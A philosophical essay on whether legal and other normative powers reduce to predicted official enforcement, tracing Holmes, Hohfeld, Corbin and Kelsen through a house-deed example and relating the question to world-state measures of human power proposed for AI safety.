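# Whether Legal and Other Normative Powers Reduce to Predicted Enforcement and Physical Control

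## Legal powers, physical control and what a reduction would claim

A normative power is an ability to change rights, duties or permissions by an act done for that purpose. People exercise such powers when they sell a car, make a promise, appoint an agent, let a guest into the garden or vote a statute through parliament. A legal power is a normative power that the law confers. Philosophers of law have argued for more than a century over what a legal power is. The prediction theory, which goes back to an 1897 lecture by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, holds that statements about legal rights, duties and powers amount to forecasts of what courts and other officials will do. Its best-known opponent, the Oxford philosopher H. L. A. Hart, argued in 1961 that it leaves out how people who accept a rule use it.

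The dispute now matters outside legal philosophy. Researchers trying to measure the power of a person or machine have written formulas based only on the states of the world an agent can bring about, with no terms for rights or duties. Whether such a formula could still account for a legal power depends on how legal power relates to physical control, the ability to bring about states of the world whether or not any rule authorises it.

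### One deed, described twice

Suppose the owner of a house can sign a deed giving it to A, sign one giving it to B, or sign nothing. Suppose too that under the local law a signed and witnessed deed transfers ownership at once (many real systems make registration the decisive step). Other people then act or fail to act. A registrar may enter the new name, a court may rule on the deed if someone contests it, and a bailiff, the officer who carries out court orders, may remove anyone who is in the house without a right to be there.

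A camera could record one history of all this, which we could describe without the word "owner". A hand moves, ink dries, a sheet of paper crosses town, and a clerk types. Some weeks later, A's furniture goes in through the front door. If B has got there first, two men arrive and carry B out.

The other history concerns who owes what to whom. Before the signing, A and B both owe the owner a duty to stay out, and she can come and go as she likes and give the house away. After she signs in A's favour, she must stay out unless A lets her in, B owes A the duty to stay out, and A has the power to pass the house on. These changes happen at the moment of signing, even if the house then stands empty for a year.

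It is unclear how the two histories connect. The signing causes the clerk to type, but it does not seem to cause A's ownership in the same way. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that someone who exercises a normative power changes obligations "normatively and not causally". Lewinsohn (2024) starts from this phrase in *The ‘natural unintelligibility’ of normative powers*. If I talk a friend into making a promise, I cause an obligation, but my friend is the one who exercises the power. Pruss (2022), in *Normative powers*, suggests one way to explain this, which is that a person does something natural, such as uttering words, in a context where doing it is part of what the new obligation consists in.

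The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld, whose vocabulary most later writers use, complained in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913) that lawyers and judges kept confusing legal relations with the physical and mental facts that give rise to them. He blamed this partly on ambiguous words. To "transfer" a watch, for example, can mean handing it over or passing the title while the watch stays where it is. He also blamed an old habit of thought, and quoted the historians Pollock and Maitland on early law, under which certain rights did not fully pass until the new holder had put his beasts on the pasture or hanged a thief on the gallows.

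Hohfeld distinguishes changes in legal relations that result from facts no human being controls from those that result from facts a person voluntarily controls. In the second case, the person whose control is paramount has the legal power to make the change.

Later writers found this too broad. Committing an assault is also a voluntary act that changes legal relations, and so is moving house, which creates duties towards new neighbours, but it would be odd to call either the exercise of a power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Rights* describes Raz's solution, on which an act exercises a legal power only if the law attaches the change to it because people can be expected to do it only to bring about that change. Signing a deed passes this test, unlike assault. In *Legal Power*, Reidhav and Lindahl (2017) instead reserve the term for acts that achieve a legal effect only if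 the actor shows an intention to achieve it.

Influence over someone who holds a legal power does not confer that power either. *A Hohfeldian Conception of Normative Powers* (Nascimento, 2025) repeats Raz's example of a husband who can get his wife to give him everything she owns. He has a great deal of power over her in the ordinary sense, but the legal power to make the gift is hers. Likewise, if a brother bullies the owner into signing in A's favour, the legal power is still the owner's.

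Hohfeld warned against confusing the legal power with the physical power to do the necessary acts, or with the privilege (his word for a permission) of doing them. In the case of the deed, a person can have one of these without another. An owner with both arms in plaster still has the legal power but may be unable to sign. A good forger can produce the signature but has no legal power. If the owner has contracted with B never to give the house to A, a deed in A's favour still transfers it, although she breaks a duty by signing.

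### Validity, nullity, sanction and official

A duty is a requirement to do or not do something. A sanction is a harm, such as a fine or prison, that the law attaches to a breach of duty. The nineteenth-century jurist John Austin based his whole theory of law on these two ideas. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism*, he held that a law is a command of the sovereign backed by a threat of harm, however small.

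An act such as signing a deed is valid when it meets the conditions that legal rules set for it to have legal effect. Diver, in *Legal Powers*, borrows a general list of these conditions from the legal philosopher Neil MacCormick. The list covers who acted and in what capacity, in what circumstances, free of what defects, by what formalities, and towards whom. A deed might require an adult owner of sound mind, under no threat, to sign before witnesses. If a condition isn't met, the act may be void, meaning that it has no legal effect, or merely voidable, meaning that it stands until a court cancels it. An owner who forgets the witnesses commits no offence and pays no fine, but she fails to give the house away. Diver points out that the parties may carry on as if a void act were valid, so the intended recipient could live in the house for some time before anyone noticed.

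The registrar, the judge and the bailiff are officials, people acting in roles that legal rules create. Enforcement is what they physically do in response to a breach or a legal act (seizing, evicting, paying out, imprisoning). Officials also hold legal powers. Hohfeld's example is the sheriff who may sell a debtor's property under a court's writ, and a legal power similarly distinguishes the bailiff from anyone else strong enough to take the goods. That is awkward for a theory that explains powers by what officials will do, because it needs a way to identify the officials.

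### Meaning, existence and matching

A reduction here is the claim that facts about powers are nothing over and above facts about predicted enforcement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006), which deals with attempts to reduce moral facts to natural ones, notes that philosophers use "reduce" sometimes for a claim about definitions and sometimes for a claim about what things are. Writers on legal powers also conflate these two claims, often along with a weaker third one.

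According to the meaning claim, "she has the power to give A the house" means something like "if she signs, officials will probably record A as owner, side with A in court and remove anyone who stays against A's wishes". G. E. Moore devised a test for such claims in 1903, when he attacked definitions of "good". He argued that if "good" simply meant "pleasant", nobody who understood the words could wonder whether a pleasant thing was good, yet people do wonder. Similarly, a competent speaker who is told that the registrar and the judge will certainly back A can still ask whether the owner had the power to make the gift, since A may have bribed them both. This is some evidence against the meaning claim, but it is not decisive, because a correct analysis might be too complicated to be obvious, and most philosophers now think Moore's original argument has serious flaws.

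Even if Moore's test succeeded completely, it would not refute the existence claim, which says that the owner's power is nothing more than the facts about what officials are likely to do, whatever the words mean. Water is H2O, for example, but nobody could have discovered this by reflecting on the word "water". *Semantic Naturalism and the New Naturalistic Fallacy* makes the general point about ethics that a claim about what moral terms mean could be false even if the matching claim about what moral properties are is true.

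The existence claim concerns what makes something a power, rather than what causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nature of Law* (2001) illustrates the difference with Austin's theory. A queen goes to war, needs money and commands a tax. The war helps to cause the tax law, but for Austin the command makes it law. A prediction theorist who makes the existence claim gives expected enforcement the role that Austin gave the command.

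One can also reduce law to something other than enforcement. Legal positivists hold that what counts as law depends on social facts and need not depend on moral merit. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry described their position as a reduction of legal validity to facts about people's conduct, beliefs and attitudes, which include much more than predicted evictions. Hart, a positivist, could ground law in what officials accept as a standard while denying that anyone's power is a prediction. Positivists do not need the meaning claim either. Green (2009) says in *Legal Positivism* that law's dependence on social facts does not rest on any particular thesis about meaning.

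The matching claim, the weakest of the three, is only that powers and predicted enforcement go together closely enough for one to stand in for the other. For example, every triangle has three angles and three sides, so a person who sorts figures by counting sides will never be wrong about the number of angles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that metaphysicians still disagree over whether having three angles and having three sides are one property or two, but the sorting works either way.

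In law, the match between power and enforcement will never be that close. Registrars make mistakes and bailiffs fall ill, so anyone who asserts a match needs to state which cases it covers and how much error is tolerable. The match can also be explained in more than one way. A prediction theorist will say that power and enforcement go together because the power just is the prospect of enforcement. A follower of Hart can accept the same correlation but say that officials put A in the house because they think the owner had the power to give it to A. While officials follow the rules, both accounts predict the same enforcement.

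The meaning claim implies the existence claim, which in turn implies the matching claim, but the reverse implications do not hold. So a critic may refute the prediction theory as an account of what lawyers mean, or even of what powers are, without refuting the matching claim.

### Why a measure of control needs only the match

A world-state power measure is a formula that scores an agent's power by which future states of the world it can bring about, and how reliably. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose one for AI systems whose task would be to preserve and increase the power of the people around them. They treat a person's goal as the set of world states in which she would have what she wanted, such as the states in which "A is living in the house" is true. Their formula takes the chance that she would reach each of many possible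 goals, discounts it for delay, and combines the results so that reliable attainment counts for more. The score depends roughly on the effective number of goals she can attain. An older measure, empowerment, instead uses the channel capacity, in bits, from an agent's actions to later states, which measures how much the agent's choice of action can affect those states.

Heitzig and Potham call the information they use structural rather than semantic because it does not depend on what things mean. Their model of the world contains states, available actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and an account of how people behave. It can omit the concept of a deed and still include the fact that when the owner makes certain marks on certain paper, a clerk, a judge and a mover tend to respond in certain ways. If they respond dependably, she can bring about either "A lives there"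 or "B lives there" by marking the paper, and her score goes up. Her legal power therefore enters the calculation through its enforcement, without being labeled as a legal power.

The matching claim is enough for this purpose. A forester who dates a tree by its rings needs the number of rings to match the tree's age in years, and she needs to know in which climates it doesn't. She does not think that "forty years old" means "having forty rings", or that a year is a kind of ring.

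Whether legal power matches physical control matters a good deal for measuring human power. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, give the sudden or gradual disempowerment of humans as one reason why power is a key concept in AI safety. Much of what people could lose in that way is legal, such as ownership, a vote, or the authority to dismiss someone or to refuse. If the match is poor, an owner whose valid deed no registrar will honour would count as having no power under a measure of physical control, while a squatter whom the bailiff won't evict would count as having plenty. Heitzig and Potham do not try to capture every notion of power, only aspects that they believe a machine could robustly infer from its model of the world. Legal power would be among those aspects only where it matches physical control.

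### Promises and consent

Most of the literature on this question deals with legal powers, which is natural because courts and bailiffs give reductionists something definite to predict. The broader notion of a normative power is more recent. Lewinsohn traces it to work by Raz in the early 1970s that generalised from legal powers. Philosophers now routinely count promising, giving permission, waiving a claim and granting forgiveness as examples.

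Suppose the owner signs nothing but tells A that A can have the house when the owner moves abroad, and no court would enforce this. Most people would still say that the owner owes it to A to keep the promise, even though there is no official conduct to predict. A reductionist could widen "enforcement" to include reproach and lost trust, but a promise made in private to someone who dies the same night may bring no reproach. The reductionist must then either deny that such a promise creates an obligation or restrict the theory to law. Restricting the theory seems more sensible, but it means giving up a general account of normative powers.

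Consent poses a different problem for the reduction. If a diary has been lying on the table all week, a friend can physically read it whether or not its owner says he may. Her permission settles whether he wrongs her by reading it, but it need not change which states of the world either of them can reach.

How serious a problem this is for the reductionist depends partly on what promising is. According to Murphy (2025), the view that promises bind as exercises of a normative power has become perhaps the prevalent one among contemporary philosophers. Murphy favours David Hume's rival account, in which the duty rests on the usefulness of a human practice. Lewinsohn, also following Hume, argues that a rational and informed person cannot make a promise without drawing on conventional norms that give the words their significance. Raz thought such a person could promise by communicating an intention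 to take on an obligation by that very communication. If Lewinsohn is right, every promise depends on a social practice that an observer could in principle find and model. But the observer would find people treating certain words as binding, and a model of that has to contain much more than a list of penalties.

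## Holmes in 1897 and law as a prediction of what courts will do

Holmes built on an account that already tied duty to the chance of suffering harm. In *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined*, his lectures of 1832, Austin defined a command as a wish expressed by someone who has both the power and the purpose to inflict some harm if the hearer does not comply. A general who courteously asks a soldier to stay at his post has given a command if he would punish a refusal, but a stranger who shouts the same words and has no power to punish has not. The hearer of a command is "liable to evil", and this liability is his duty. Austin thought that "command", "duty" and "sanction" all stood for one complex idea, and that each word emphasized a different part of it.

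The theologian William Paley seemed to hold that only a violent motive could create an obligation. Austin answered that "the smallest chance of incurring the smallest evil" is enough to create a duty, and that greater or more probable harm only makes people more likely to obey. He held that no reward, however large, creates a duty, because an offer of money persuades people without obliging them.

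In this theory, laws are the general commands of a sovereign, a person or body that most people habitually obey and that habitually obeys no one else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Austin*, Austin had to treat laws that repeal other laws as exceptions to this definition. A parliament that repeals a tax uses a legal power without ordering or threatening anyone.

Holmes kept Austin's tie between duty and harm but thought Austin was wrong about where to find law. *The Descending Trail* (Alschuler, 1997) quotes an earlier piece in which Holmes said that courts may decline to follow a precedent or may interpret a statute until nothing remains of it, so what matters to lawyers is what the judges say the sovereign wants. *Holmes's Path* (Seipp, 1997) records that by 1872 Holmes had written that the only question for a lawyer is how the judges will act.

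### The lawyer's forecast

Holmes gave the speech *The Path of the Law* on 8 January 1897, at the opening of a new building for Boston University's law school. He was fifty-five and a judge on the highest court of Massachusetts. He said that people pay lawyers because judges command the force of the state, which is much stronger than any client, and clients want to know when they risk running into it. He concluded that the object of legal study is prediction. He described statutes and law reports as containing old prophecies about "the cases in which the axe will fall", and said that general rules make these prophecies easier to remember.

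Holmes's view of law as prediction also explains which facts matter. A lawyer describing how his client made a contract does not mention that the client wore a white hat, because the hat will not change what the courts do.

Holmes then criticized theorists for imagining that a duty exists first and that the law adds penalties afterwards. A legal duty, he said, is "nothing but a prediction" that a court will make a person suffer in some way if he does or fails to do certain things, and so is a legal right. Holmes's definition, unlike Austin's, does not require anybody to want the person to comply.

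Holmes uses the figure of the bad man to keep this separate from morality. The bad man cares nothing for his neighbours' ethical rules but wants to keep his money and stay out of jail. Holmes advised anyone who wanted to know "the law and nothing else" to look at it as this man would. Strasser, in *Holmes on Law and Morality*, explains that a good man would serve less well because he might act as the law requires even if it didn't require it, so we couldn't tell from his conduct what the law was adding.

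Much of Holmes's concern was that lawyers use terms such as "right", "duty" and "malice", which also have a moral sense, and slip from one sense to the other without noticing. He told the story of a parson who, three centuries earlier, had preached about a man who helped to torture a martyr and then died in torment. The man was in fact alive, heard the sermon and sued. He lost because the judge took "malice" to mean ill will, and the parson had told the story innocently. By 1897 a speaker could be liable for a damaging falsehood without any ill will, although lawyers still pleaded that he had acted maliciously. A client who relied on the everyday meaning of "malice" would therefore wrongly predict what a court would do.

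Luban points out in *The Bad Man and the Good Lawyer* that Holmes's bad man asks his lawyer what a court would do about his conduct if it came to trial, but never how likely it is to come to trial. Someone who cared only about material consequences would surely ask both. He would want to know, for example, that the tax authorities pick only about two returns in a hundred for random audits. Luban concludes that the bad man is a rather law-abiding character. Strasser notices the same gap, and adds that the bad man also ignores the customers and friends he might lose by paying a fine. Strasser thinks Holmes left such things out on purpose, to isolate the effect of the law.

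So "what the courts will do in fact" could mean two things. It could mean what a court would order if it had the case and knew the facts, or it could mean the overall chance that anything will happen at all. Alschuler has an example where these come apart. Someone who murders a solitary homeless person in an alley at three in the morning will probably get away with it. The best overall forecast is that the courts will do nothing, but the killing is still unlawful. (Austin's theory can handle this case, since a small chance of punishment is still a chance.)

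The conditional forecast gives the right answer in the murder case. Alschuler objects that it abandons the point of view of the bad man, who does not care why he escapes. The conditional forecast also makes the reduction harder, because it refers to a court that hears the case honestly and with full information, and Holmes never said what makes a group of people a court. Alschuler imagines arming his law students, capturing the town of Micanopy in Florida and issuing judgments there. He could predict with some confidence that his students would enforce the judgments, but he still would not be a court, so the prediction theorist again needs a way to identify the officials.

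### Fines, mill dams and broken contracts

Holmes supported his view of duty with pairs of cases in which lawyers see a difference and the bad man does not. One pair is a fine and a tax of the same amount on the same act. The bad man pays the same sum either way. It makes no difference to him whether the statute claims to forbid the act or to allow it, unless some further legal consequence follows. (Hart replied in 1961 that a fine, unlike a tax, is a response to the breach of a rule.)

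Another pair involves the mill acts, statutes that let a mill owner flood a neighbour's land with a dam if he paid for it. Holmes compared this with conversion, the wrongful taking of someone else's property, in a case where the taker can no longer give it back. Both takers pay only the fair value of what they took, as assessed by a jury, yet lawyers call one taking right and the other wrong. Holmes could think of only two other legal consequences of calling an act wrong, and he thought the law could abolish both without much disturbance. A wrongdoer who pays all the damages for a joint wrong cannot recover a share from the others, and a contract to do a prohibited act is unlawful.

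This last difference is less trivial than Holmes suggested, and it concerns a power. A mill owner who hires a builder to raise his dam can sue if the builder does not turn up, but a man cannot sue a thief he hired for failing to steal. So when the law prohibits an act, it also removes people's power to bind one another to do it. A prediction theorist can restate this as a forecast that the court will dismiss the suit. Even so, a bad man would want to know which of his plans the law treats as wrong.

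Holmes's most notorious example is contract. At common law, he said, a person's duty to keep a contract is only a prediction that he will have to pay damages if he breaks it. He even spoke of people who "commit a contract" as they might commit a tort (a civil wrong such as trespass or slander). In both cases the person has to pay, but someone who commits a contract is excused if the promised event happens.

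A year earlier Holmes had tried to win over Edward Harriman, a young contracts scholar, by letter. In the letter, which Seipp quotes, Holmes denied that anyone who makes a contract also promises to pay if they fail to perform it. In his view, the law attaches the liability to pay, and performance removes it. Harriman politely declined to adopt the idea.

Holmes cited as authority the seventeenth-century judge Edward Coke in Bromage v. Genning. A man had agreed to grant a lease, and the other party sued in the Welsh marches to make him do it. Coke thought that this would defeat the man's intention, which was to choose between granting the lease and paying damages. Holmes admitted that courts of his own day would not go so far. Courts of equity sometimes ordered "specific performance", which required a party to do what he had promised, and they could jail him if he refused. Holmes conceded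 that it made sense to speak of a duty in these cases, but he considered them too few to base a general theory on.

Seipp found that Holmes himself had written an opinion ordering specific performance three days before the lecture. His friend Frederick Pollock, an English jurist, pointed out that German law treated performance as the normal remedy and damages as the exception. Pollock also asked how it could be wrong to persuade someone to break a contract if the contract only gave him a choice between performing and paying. That would only be persuading him to choose one lawful option over the other. Yet Holmes, as a judge, had issued an injunction to stop strikers from persuading people to break their contracts with an employer.

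Luban makes a similar point about punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. Courts have set some of the largest awards at exactly the amount that the defendant hoped to gain by paying instead of obeying. These courts did not treat payment as an acceptable alternative to obedience.

These objections show that "perform or pay" was a poor forecast. They do not refute the idea that a duty is a prediction, because courts also order injunctions and punitive damages, and a lawyer can forecast them. To improve the forecast, Holmes would have had to include many responses that judges give because they regard breach as a wrong.

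### Contracts, beer and the power to legislate

Holmes said very little about powers. He had a theory of duties, which he briefly extended to rights, but he did not ask what makes someone able to sell a house, appoint an agent or pass a law. Arthur Corbin, a contracts scholar at Yale, later extended the prediction theory to powers. But two passages in Holmes's lecture come close to the subject.

Holmes argued that "all contracts are formal", meaning that a contract depends on the agreement of two sets of external signs rather than of two minds. Suppose two people sign a contract for one of them to deliver a lecture but do not mention a date. One thinks it means within a week, and the other thinks it means whenever he is ready. The court decides that it means within a reasonable time, and both are bound to something neither of them intended. If the sign is a letter of acceptance, the contract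 exists once the letter arrives, even if a third person snatches it away before anyone has read it.

This helps anyone who wants to describe powers from the outside, because an observer who knows which signs count can tell when people have made a contract without reading their minds. It is also compatible with Reidhav and Lindahl's view that a person exercising a legal power must show an intention but need not have one.

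But the point about signs does not reduce the power to anything. Hart could agree with all of it, since a rule can make certain signs binding on the people who make them. For a reduction, Holmes would have needed to add that the signs bind because courts will respond to them, and he did not say so here. He also distinguished a contract from the paper it is written on. Under the old law of bonds, a creditor could lose his claim because a stranger had torn off the seal. Holmes regarded this as primitive, and said that an ordinary written contract depends on the parties having exchanged their written words, not on the survival of the document.

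In the other passage, which is about legislation, Holmes considered whether morality limits what can be law. No legislature would dare to pass some imaginable statutes, because people would rebel. Holmes argued that this limit depends on the habits of a particular people and may have little to do with right and wrong, even though it can look like a moral limit. He had once heard the naturalist Louis Agassiz say that Germans would revolt if the price of a glass of beer rose by two cents. Holmes said that a statute imposing such an increase would be "empty words" because nobody could enforce it, not because it was wrong.

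Suppose a legislature passes the beer statute by a proper vote. By the ordinary tests of validity, it is now law, and innkeepers have a duty to charge two cents more. But Holmes defines a duty as a prediction that a court will make people suffer for a breach. If the public would revolt before any court could do so, that prediction is false. The innkeepers therefore have no new duty, and the legislature seems to have had no power to give them one, even if the constitution authorized it to.

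Holmes did not take that last step. His remark makes enforceability necessary for legislation but not sufficient, so it does not quite reduce legislative power to enforceability. He spoke of "the statute-making power" as already in place, and did not suggest that an armed gang could legislate about beer just by being able to control its price. "Empty words" might also mean only that the statute would be useless, and a useless statute can still be valid. I would not put much weight on that milder reading, though, given how Holmes defined law elsewhere in the lecture. Luban also takes him to believe that unenforced law is not law.

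If public resistance can make a statute ineffective, a prediction theorist has little apparent reason to concentrate on courts. Luban observes that courts depend on sheriffs and police, who in turn depend on citizens' cooperation. A court order that the sheriff cannot be bothered to carry out does not matter to the bad man. Alschuler says that a more consistent Holmes would have defined law as prophecies of what the sheriff will do. But a sheriff who ignores a court order is acting unlawfully, and the revised definition cannot account for this. The beer drinkers raise the same difficulty, because they can prevent the statute from having any effect but do not have the legal power to repeal it.

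### A definition of law or advice to lawyers

Holmes put limits on his claims. He said his "single end" was learning and understanding the law, and he asked his audience to imagine, only for the moment, that they were indifferent to greater things. He expected nobody to mistake this for cynicism. He called the law the "external deposit of our moral life" and said its practice tends to make good citizens. He also described his remarks as a series of hints, not a detailed theory. But he said he largely shared the bad man's view, and he recommended washing the notion of duty in "cynical acid".

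The legal scholar Thomas Grey argues that Holmes offered prediction as a useful guideline for practising lawyers, not as a general truth about the nature of law. Alschuler and Strasser both discuss this reading. A standard objection to Holmes is that a judge who wants to know the law cannot find it by predicting her own decision. Grey's reading would dispose of this objection, because it implies that Holmes was not addressing judges.

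Alschuler thinks Holmes used the same language too often, and in too many settings, for this to be right. In 1909, writing for the United States Supreme Court, Holmes described law as a statement of when the public force will be brought to bear on people through the courts. In 1918 he called a right "the hypostasis of a prophecy", meaning that people imagine a thing where there is only a forecast. Neither remark was advice to students. Strasser adds that Holmes chose to publish the lecture in the *Harvard Law Review*, whose readers were mostly legal professionals. But Strasser does not think Holmes meant prediction to cover everything that judges, legislators or even lawyers do.

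Luban's reading differs from both. He argues that the prediction theory does not imply that one must look at law as a bad man would, nor the reverse. Law could be a prediction of what courts will do even if people had a moral duty to obey it in spirit, a duty the bad man would overlook. And even if the bad man were right that only material consequences matter, the prediction theory could still be false, because people other than judges cause many of those consequences.

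Luban notes that Holmes called the law reports prophecies, and judges wrote the reports. He suggests that, for Holmes, a judge predicts where the law is heading, and later judges can prove her wrong. This reading avoids the objection that a judge would be predicting her own decision. Luban still rejects this view of judging, because asking where the law is heading differs from asking what would be good for the community.

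He also objects to using the bad man merely as a study aid. Suppose an employer asks what she has to do to comply with workplace safety laws. A lawyer who replies that inspectors visit fewer than four per cent of workplaces a year has told her something about her chances of evading the law, but has not answered her question.

Alschuler makes the stronger case about what Holmes came to believe, although remarks from 1909 and 1918 are weaker evidence of what Holmes meant in 1897. In the lecture, Holmes did not distinguish a claim about what "duty" means from a claim about what a duty is, or either of these from the more modest claim that a lawyer can safely treat duties as predictions. The modest claim is enough if he was only giving advice, and an occasional undetected murder does not refute it. But if he was defining law, the murder in the alley is a counterexample unless he changes the definition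 to what a court would do with the facts before it.

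## From duties to powers in Corbin, Kelsen and Ross, 1913 to 1958

Holmes could explain a duty as a prediction that whoever breaches it will suffer, but nobody can breach a power. A court has nothing to punish when an owner never gives her house away, or when she tries to and forgets the witnesses. A prediction theorist therefore needs a different kind of prediction to explain her power to make the gift.

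### Hohfeld's eight relations

Hohfeld complained that lawyers tried to force every legal relation into the terms "right" and "duty". His 1913 essay instead used eight terms in four pairs, each matching one person's position with another's. If A has a right that B stay out of the house, B has a duty to A to stay out. If A has a privilege of going in, B has a "no-right", meaning no claim that A stay out. If the owner has a power to change A's legal position, A has a liability, which can be welcome, as when the owner can give A the house. If the owner cannot change A's position, she has a disability and A has an immunity.

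Orunesu and Rodríguez (2019), in *A revision of the theory of fundamental legal concepts*, repeat the jurist Genaro Carrió's example distinguishing a privilege from a right. Each boxer in a ring has the privilege of hitting the other, but neither has a right that the other not interfere. One of Hohfeld's examples of a power is an owner's ability to abandon a movable thing and so give up her rights in it.

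Hohfeld did not say what legal relations consist of. He thought formal definitions of them were useless, as Orunesu and Rodríguez explain, and relied instead on examples and the links among the eight terms. His table therefore supports neither the prediction theory nor its opponents.

### Corbin's forecast about forecasts

In 1919, a year after Hohfeld's death, his Yale colleague Arthur Corbin published "Legal Analysis and Terminology" in the *Yale Law Journal*. Corbin adopted Hohfeld's legal relations and added an account of what they are. He wrote that to say a legal relation exists between two people is to predict what society, acting through its courts or executive agents, will do or not do for one of them and against the other.

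Corbin's example was an intruder in someone's house. We can predict that the police will remove the intruder, a court will award damages, and the sheriff will collect them. We express this by saying that the householder had a right and the intruder a duty. If the householder had invited the visitor in, we would predict none of this and would say that the visitor had a privilege of entering.

Corbin defined a power as one person's ability to create new legal relations for another by her own voluntary act. On his general account, each of those relations is a prediction. So a power is a second-order prediction that a certain act will change which predictions about duties are true.

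Corbin did not put this in symbols, but it is easy to do. Write P(X | Y) for the probability of X if Y were to happen. A simple formula for the deed would be that the owner has the power to give A the house if, for some later official act,

P(official act | she signs) ≠ P(official act | she does not sign).

This is nearly right, but it fails when everyone behaves well. Suppose B has no interest in the house and the country keeps no land register. Officials will then do nothing whether or not the owner signs, although her signature makes A the owner. What changes is the forecast of what officials would do if B moved in. A better formula therefore includes the trespass on both sides:

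When B moves in and A complains, officials are more likely to remove B if she has signed than if she has not.

Perhaps the probability on the left is 0.9 and the one on the right is 0.05, because without a deed A is a stranger and nobody would act on A's complaints about the house. The difference between the two is the owner's power over B's duty to A, which exists even if B never goes near the house.

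Other powers require higher orders of prediction. Corbin had analysed an offer as giving the other party a power to accept. If a stranger writes "I accept" to a man who has offered nothing, no court will respond to the letter. If the man has offered to sell his horse, the same letter makes it likely that a court would award damages if he refused to hand it over. The letter changes the likely result of a refusal, and the offer changes the effect of the letter, so his power to make the offer is a third-order prediction. A parliament that can rewrite the law of contract has a power of a still higher order, but predictions of every order ultimately concern what the same sheriffs and bailiffs will do.

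Corbin's account handles invalid acts well. An unwitnessed deed does not change the forecasts about B, so the owner has not exercised a power, and the account does not need to posit a punishment for forgetting witnesses. Apart from the word "official", the formula contains only acts, states of the world and probabilities, which are also the components of the world-state power measures that Heitzig and Potham propose.

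However, the formula covers too many acts. Like Hohfeld's broad definition, it counts an assault as the exercise of a power, because a blow changes the forecast of what officials will make the attacker pay. It also counts bribing the registrar and the judge, because this raises A's chances of getting B removed. A prediction theorist could exclude the blow and the bribe by requiring officials to respond for the right sort of reason, but the forecast would then have to cover their reasons as well as their movements.

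Corbin's definition of a duty mentions what society commands as well as what it will penalize, so he did not rely on prediction alone. Orunesu and Rodríguez credit him with identifying Hohfeld's duty and privilege with the ordinary notions of obligation and permission. Corbin's reduction is incomplete if "commands" means more than "will penalize", and otherwise the word is redundant.

Several American lawyers known as legal realists took similar views in the 1930s. Karl Llewellyn told law students in *The Bramble Bush* (1930) that what officials do about disputes is the law. The owner's power would then depend on how courts treat deeds like hers, not on the written rule. Jerome Frank held in *Law and the Modern Mind* (1930) that lawyers can only guess at the law on a particular set of facts until a court has decided on them. On his view, the owner can only guess that she has the power to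 make the gift.

Felix Cohen, in "Transcendental Nonsense and the Functional Approach" (1935), wanted to translate terms such as "title" and "contract" into descriptions of how courts behave. He criticized judges for circular reasoning when they protected a trade name because it was valuable property, since its value depended on that protection. The same criticism applies to a judge who upholds a deed because the owner had the power to make it, if having the power just means that judges will uphold the deed.

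### Kelsen's bandit and his if-clauses

A gang leader whose men evict anyone he names also satisfies Corbin's formula, and Corbin, like Holmes, did not say what makes a group of people a court. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, in *General Theory of Law and State* (1945), started from a similar case, a bandit who orders someone to hand over cash. The bandit may well be able to enforce the order, but it does not bind anyone. In Kelsen's view, an order binds only if a norm, a rule about what ought to happen, authorizes the speaker to give it, and an authorized order binds even if the speaker has no physical power over the hearer. Kelsen accused Austin of confusing a command with a binding command.

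Kelsen traced each authorization back to an earlier one. A man's imprisonment is a legal act rather than a kidnapping because a judge ordered it, a criminal statute authorized the judge's order, and the constitution authorized the statute. An older constitution may have authorized the present one, but eventually we reach a constitution that no earlier law authorized. Kelsen said that lawyers presuppose that people ought to behave as the makers of this first constitution laid down. He called this presupposition the basic norm.

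Force still has a central place in the theory, because Kelsen thought that every complete legal norm specifies when officials ought to use it. Tusseau (2021), in *Hans Kelsen's Allgemeine Theorie der Normen and Power-Conferring Norms*, traces this idea to Kelsen's first major book, from 1911. Kelsen argued there that law expresses the will of the state, and that one can will only one's own behaviour, so legal norms must concern what the state's officials do. The basic form is "if somebody kills, an official ought to punish him". "Do not kill" merely follows from this, and *Empowerment*, a study of Kelsen's theory of norms, notes that he called it "superfluous".

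The rules on deeds, wills and parliaments do not tell officials to punish anyone, so for most of his career Kelsen treated them as fragments of norms. Tusseau quotes an example from 1932 about a constitutional monarchy. If an elected parliament votes that thieves must be punished, the monarch approves, the official bulletin publishes the law and someone steals, then the thief ought to be punished. The constitution's rules on legislation are some of the conditions in this if-clause.

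The rule on deeds would fit a similar sentence. If parliament has passed the statute on deeds, the owner has signed a deed in A's favour before witnesses, B moves in without A's consent, and A sues, then an official ought to remove B. The owner's power is her ability to make one of these conditions true.

Kelsen's use of "ought to" where Corbin has "will" makes a large difference. If the bailiff never comes, "an official will remove B" was wrong as a forecast. Kelsen's sentence is still correct, and it gives us a standard for judging what the bailiff did. Kelsen likewise holds that the rule against theft stays valid when a thief escapes and no judge can apply it to him. The murder in the alley is a problem for a plain forecast but not for Kelsen's account.

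Kelsen also had a general argument against reducing norms to facts. If the validity of law were the same as its effectiveness, he wrote, we could no longer say that someone's behaviour conforms to the law or violates it, because we would be comparing behaviour with itself. This argument works against anyone who identifies a rule with what people do. It is less effective against Corbin, who could compare what B does with what officials are likely to do about it. But Corbin has more trouble when officials break the law, since he would need to predict how other officials will respond, and there may be no other officials to respond.

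### Effectiveness as a condition

Kelsen nevertheless gave the facts of enforcement a role. He held that a legal norm is valid only if it belongs to a system that people by and large follow. Effectiveness is, in his words, "a condition, not the reason of validity". For example, if republicans overthrow a monarchy and people start to follow the new constitution, lawyers treat the new order as valid, but if the attempt fails, the same acts count as treason under the old constitution. Which basic norm lawyers presuppose therefore depends on which constitution people follow, but a particular statute is still valid because the right people made it in the right way.

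This has an odd consequence if the owner signs her deed under the monarchy and the republic keeps the old law of property. According to Kelsen, the new order adopts rules with the same content, which owe their validity to the new constitution, so the old rules do not really continue. An observer would see the same clerk typing at the same desk, but A's title would rest on different legal grounds.

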